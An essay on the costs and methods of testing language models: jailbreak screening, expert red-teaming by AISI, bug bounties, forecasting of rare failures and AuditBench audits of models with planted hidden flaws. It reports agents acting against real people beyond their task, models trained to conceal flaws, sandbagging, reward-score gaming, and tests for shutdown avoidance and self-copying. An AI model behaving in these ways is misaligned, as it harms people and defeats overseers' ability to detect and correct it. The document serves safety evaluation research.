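Much of the saving in a test like this comes from dropping bad attacks early. FAR.AI tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept it only if it worked on at least four. A jailbreak that works on 75% of requests passes this screen about 97% of the time, while one that works on 10% passes about 0.5% of the time. FAR.AI also modeled the cost of finding a universal jailbreak in each domain. For the two weaker models, excluding biology, where random search found none, an attacker who screens first pays $102 to $581, while one who gives every candidate the full test of about 100 requests pays $719 to $6,200.

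*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns that finding no jailbreak is "not a certificate of safety". FAR.AI left out every attack that adapts to the target's responses, so the test doesn't show how much adaptive search would find. Its judge also missed about 24% of the successes that people recognized. For the two stronger models, the broad-sampling column of the invented budget has in effect reached zero, and more static attacks would probably waste money.

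### What attacks cost once the crude ones fail

The best public record of expert effort is the December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. It compares two leading systems released six months apart. On the older one, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that got answers to biological misuse requests. On the newer one, getting the same result took more than seven hours and required a new attack. At an assumed $150 an hour, the cost of the expert's time rose from $25 to over $1,000. AISI had still found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

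Those hours depend heavily on what the attacker asks for. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) described a model that took AISI about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took from 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes the improvement to investment in defenses, since more capable models were only slightly harder to break. He also expects attacks to keep getting more sophisticated, as they have each time the defenses improved.

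A 2026 test of GPT-5.5 shows why a developer should still pay for experts after crude attacks have failed. FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks on that model and found no universal jailbreak. AISI's experts had earlier taken six hours to develop one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI updated its defenses after AISI's test, so the two results may describe different safeguards. AISI couldn't confirm that the final version of those defenses worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem.

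Companies also buy this kind of effort from the public. Anthropic trained classifiers, separate models that screen its chatbot's inputs and outputs. In the first test of a prototype, participants had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with one jailbreak. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports 183 active participants and an estimated 3,000 hours or more of work over two months. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* reported that the reward was $15,000 and that nobody fully succeeded. At $150 an hour, 3,000 hours would have cost $450,000, so a bounty is a very cheap way to buy attempts, although most participants are probably less skilled than AISI's staff.

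Anthropic then opened an eight-level challenge to the public. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. Four teams passed every level and shared $55,000, which is about 18 cents per chat. One team had a universal jailbreak, one had a nearly universal jailbreak, and two used several separate jailbreaks. The results show that 3,000 hours without a success is poor evidence that nobody will succeed. The two tests used different tasks, so the results don't show that the safeguard had become weaker.

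An average success rate doesn't show whether a determined person can find one attack that works on everything. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that the first classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but that figure measures only how much of a particular mix of attacks gets through. Anthropic kept paying to find out whether a universal jailbreak was possible. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for one that worked on an updated version.

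OpenAI's rewards have gone up as well. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that got the model to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry, and $10,000 to the first team that did it with several prompts. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same $25,000 for one prompt but required only five answers, which is easier if the questions are equally hard. A prompt with an 80% chance of success on each question would succeed on all ten 11% of the time and on all five 33% of the time. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) made the program permanent, limited it to accepted applicants and doubled the reward to $50,000.

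The profit rule for attackers also applies to bounty hunters. Someone who values their time at $150 an hour and expects to need 100 hours needs a 60% chance of winning $25,000 to break even, but only a 30% chance of winning $50,000. The higher reward is consistent with safeguards becoming harder to break, but OpenAI may also care more about biological misuse as its models improve, so the size of the reward doesn't measure what the attack costs.

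### Failures that need no attacker

A model may do something its developers and users never wanted even when no one is trying to make it, so alignment covers more than resisting people who want harmful answers. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which AISI had given AI agents internet access. In a small number of runs, the agents acted against real people in ways that went beyond their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests while it tightened its controls.

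Small tests often miss rare failures that can still occur in deployment. A deployed model gets far more prompts, and small chances add up over them, just as they do over repeated jailbreak attempts. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. A test of 1,000 such prompts would produce no failures 99.9% of the time.

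Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures across a large number of prompts from a small test. They measure the probability that each prompt leads to a failure, rather than only recording whether it did. They do this either by sampling many answers or by reading off the probability the model gives to a particular answer. A prompt that never led to a failure in the test can still have a measurable probability of 0.1%, and a few prompts usually have far higher probabilities than the rest.

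They convert each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. For many kinds of distribution, the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above $\psi$ is close to a straight line at the high end:

$$\log \Pr(\text{score} > \psi) \approx a\psi + b,$$

where $a$ is negative. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds is the one where the left side equals $-\log n$. Solving for it and converting back to a probability $p_n$ gives

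$$-\log p_n \approx C\,n^{-c},$$

with $c = -1/a$ and $C = e^{b/a}$. This is the same kind of curve that Hughes and colleagues found for Best-of-N, but it describes the most dangerous prompt among $n$ instead of the share of requests that an attacker breaks.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a failure probability of 0.01%, and the worst in 1,000 has 0.1%. The value of $-\log p_n$ has dropped from 9.21 to 6.91, which is a quarter. If it drops by another quarter with every tenfold increase, the worst prompt in 100,000 fails about 2% of the time and the worst in a million about 5%. (A real forecast would use ten points instead of two.)

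Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how likely the worst of up to 90,000 prompts was to elicit dangerous chemical or biological information. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but the others could be far off, since the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Underestimates are the more dangerous error for safety, and the method produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

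Researchers tested for harmful behavior that can occur without an attacker. They wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They used a small test to forecast the highest probability of a bad answer. The forecast was off by 0.05 on average, but by 0.14 when no prompt in the small test had made the bad answer more likely than not, which is when a developer would need the forecast. Multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to what an agent does over a long task.

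The same method can help divide a budget. Jones and colleagues compared two models that could write attack prompts, a cheap one and a better one that they priced at 10 to 100 times as much. Forecasts based on a small trial of both were right about which model would find the more dangerous prompt in 63% of 223 cases. Always choosing the more frequent winner would have been right 54% of the time. The forecasts were right 79% of the time when the choice made more than a 100-fold difference. Because the overall improvement is modest, a developer who can afford it should probably keep spending something on both models.

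Measuring these small probabilities takes a lot of compute if each prompt needs hundreds of answers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes estimating them by adaptively sampling the model's internal activations, and the estimates could be used in forecasts like these. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In AISI's trials, this cut the number of planned runs by 57 to 97%, but those trials used ordinary benchmarks such as mathematics questions. Stopping early is riskiest when the event is rare, so the tool requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

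None of these methods deals with prompts of a new kind. Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same source, that nobody adapts to the model, and that the tester already knows which failure to look for.

### Audits of models with planted flaws

An audit has to find out what is wrong with a model. To measure how well audits work, researchers plant a flaw in a model, train the model not to admit it, and see whether an auditor who hasn't been told what the flaw is can identify it.

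Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 such models from the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 flaws, such as flattering users or opposing the regulation of AI. They planted the flaws by training the models on either example conversations or invented documents describing the behavior. They also trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method.

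The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and in most tests it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to name ten possible flaws, and the audit succeeded if one of them was right. The table shows some of the 13 setups.

| What the agent had besides chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text for the target to continue outside the chat format, written by a second model | 58.0% |
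| Simulated user messages, drawn out by a second model | 53.2% |
| Forced openings for the target's answers, written by a second model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| A white-box tool that pushes the target's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

Plain chat did better than some specialized tools, but black-box tools that sent the target many varied prompts did best. When the agent was left to apply the same three black-box techniques on its own, its success rate fell back to about 35%, and it often didn't use them at all.

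White-box tools helped on some models. When the flaw came from documents and the training against confessing was the milder kind, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference when the flaw came from conversations and the training against confessing was the same. When that training was stronger, they lowered the rate by nearly 4 points. Results also varied a lot between individual models. On a model that was secretly hostile to AI regulation, plain chat succeeded in 1 of 16 audits, a tool that breaks activations into readable features succeeded in 8, and the second model's forced openings succeeded in 15. A model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers was hard to catch with any white-box tool, but simulated user messages exposed it in 14 or 15 of 16 audits.

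At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, 25,000 tokens cost about 13 cents, so such an audit is cheap even if the true cost is many times higher. The token limit didn't count what the tools produced, so the agents with a second model used more computation than the agents that only chatted, and the comparison doesn't show which approach is best for the same money. White-box tools also took a lot of work to make usable, and nobody has estimated the cost of that work.

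A tool with a lower average detection rate can still be worth buying if it finds different flaws. Plain chat caught a tendency to defer to users in 17 of 64 audits and a planted concern for animal welfare in 60. With Petri's transcripts, the numbers were 41 and 37. If audits were independent, two rounds of chat would catch these flaws 73% of the time on average, while one round of each method would catch them 85% of the time. So for these two flaws, Petri's transcripts are a better second purchase than another round of chat, even though they look worse overall. The two methods differed most visibly on these flaws, so the usual gain is probably smaller.

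Audits by people have also produced mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that in a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden aim of gaming the scores used in its training. They also report that in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), access to the models' outputs alone wasn't enough to identify the ones that deliberately did badly on tests. A small budget should therefore start with varied prompting but include some white-box work, particularly for models that may be hiding what they can do. Stronger agents may also make better use of white-box tools than Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

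### Rare failures that would do great harm

Moving money toward whatever finds the most failures ignores how much damage each failure does. Suppose a model will have 100 million conversations. One failure happens once in 1,000 conversations and does $10 of damage each time, for a total of $1 million. Another happens once in 100 million and does $1 billion of damage, so the expected loss is $1 billion. Testing 100,000 random conversations would turn up the minor failure about 100 times and have a 0.1% chance of turning up the major one. A budget based on the number of failures found would therefore go almost entirely to the minor failure.

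It helps to weight each find by the harm it prevents. If each expert find in the invented budget prevented ten times as much harm as the others, the experts' share of the $100,000 should rise from $30,000 to at least $50,000. Companies already do something similar by putting most of their effort into biological misuse, which is probably why AISI needed hours there and only minutes elsewhere.

But weights only work for failures that somebody has found or imagined, and sampling can't rule out the rest. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in a million runs, a tester needs about three million runs without one. That costs $30,000 at a cent per run, but a long agent task might cost closer to a dollar, which would bring the total to $3 million. Forecasting reduces the number of runs needed if some prompts almost cause the failure, but there may be no such prompts for a backdoor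 that responds only to a secret phrase.

There are also reasons to limit spending on rare failures. Jones and colleagues point out that an optimizer can find failures too rare to happen in practice, and can miss real ones by searching in the wrong place or getting stuck. If the imagined harm is large enough, it can also justify any amount of spending on a search that never finds anything.

The objection to the rule seems right to me, but cheap testing is still the best way to find ordinary failures and measure how common they are. A sensible developer would set aside part of the budget for severe failures before testing starts, and would not cut that part just because it finds little. A better way to judge it is to plant flaws and measure how many the auditors catch. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of hiding a serious flaw, and the auditors never raise false alarms. If they catch 58% of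 planted flaws, as the best setup in *AuditBench* did, a clean audit lowers the chance to about 4.5%. If they catch 22%, the average across tools on the hardest group of models, it only falls to 8%. Even these figures are optimistic because they assume no false alarms. Every model in *AuditBench* had a flaw and the agent always named ten suspects, so we don't know how often it would report a flaw in a sound model.
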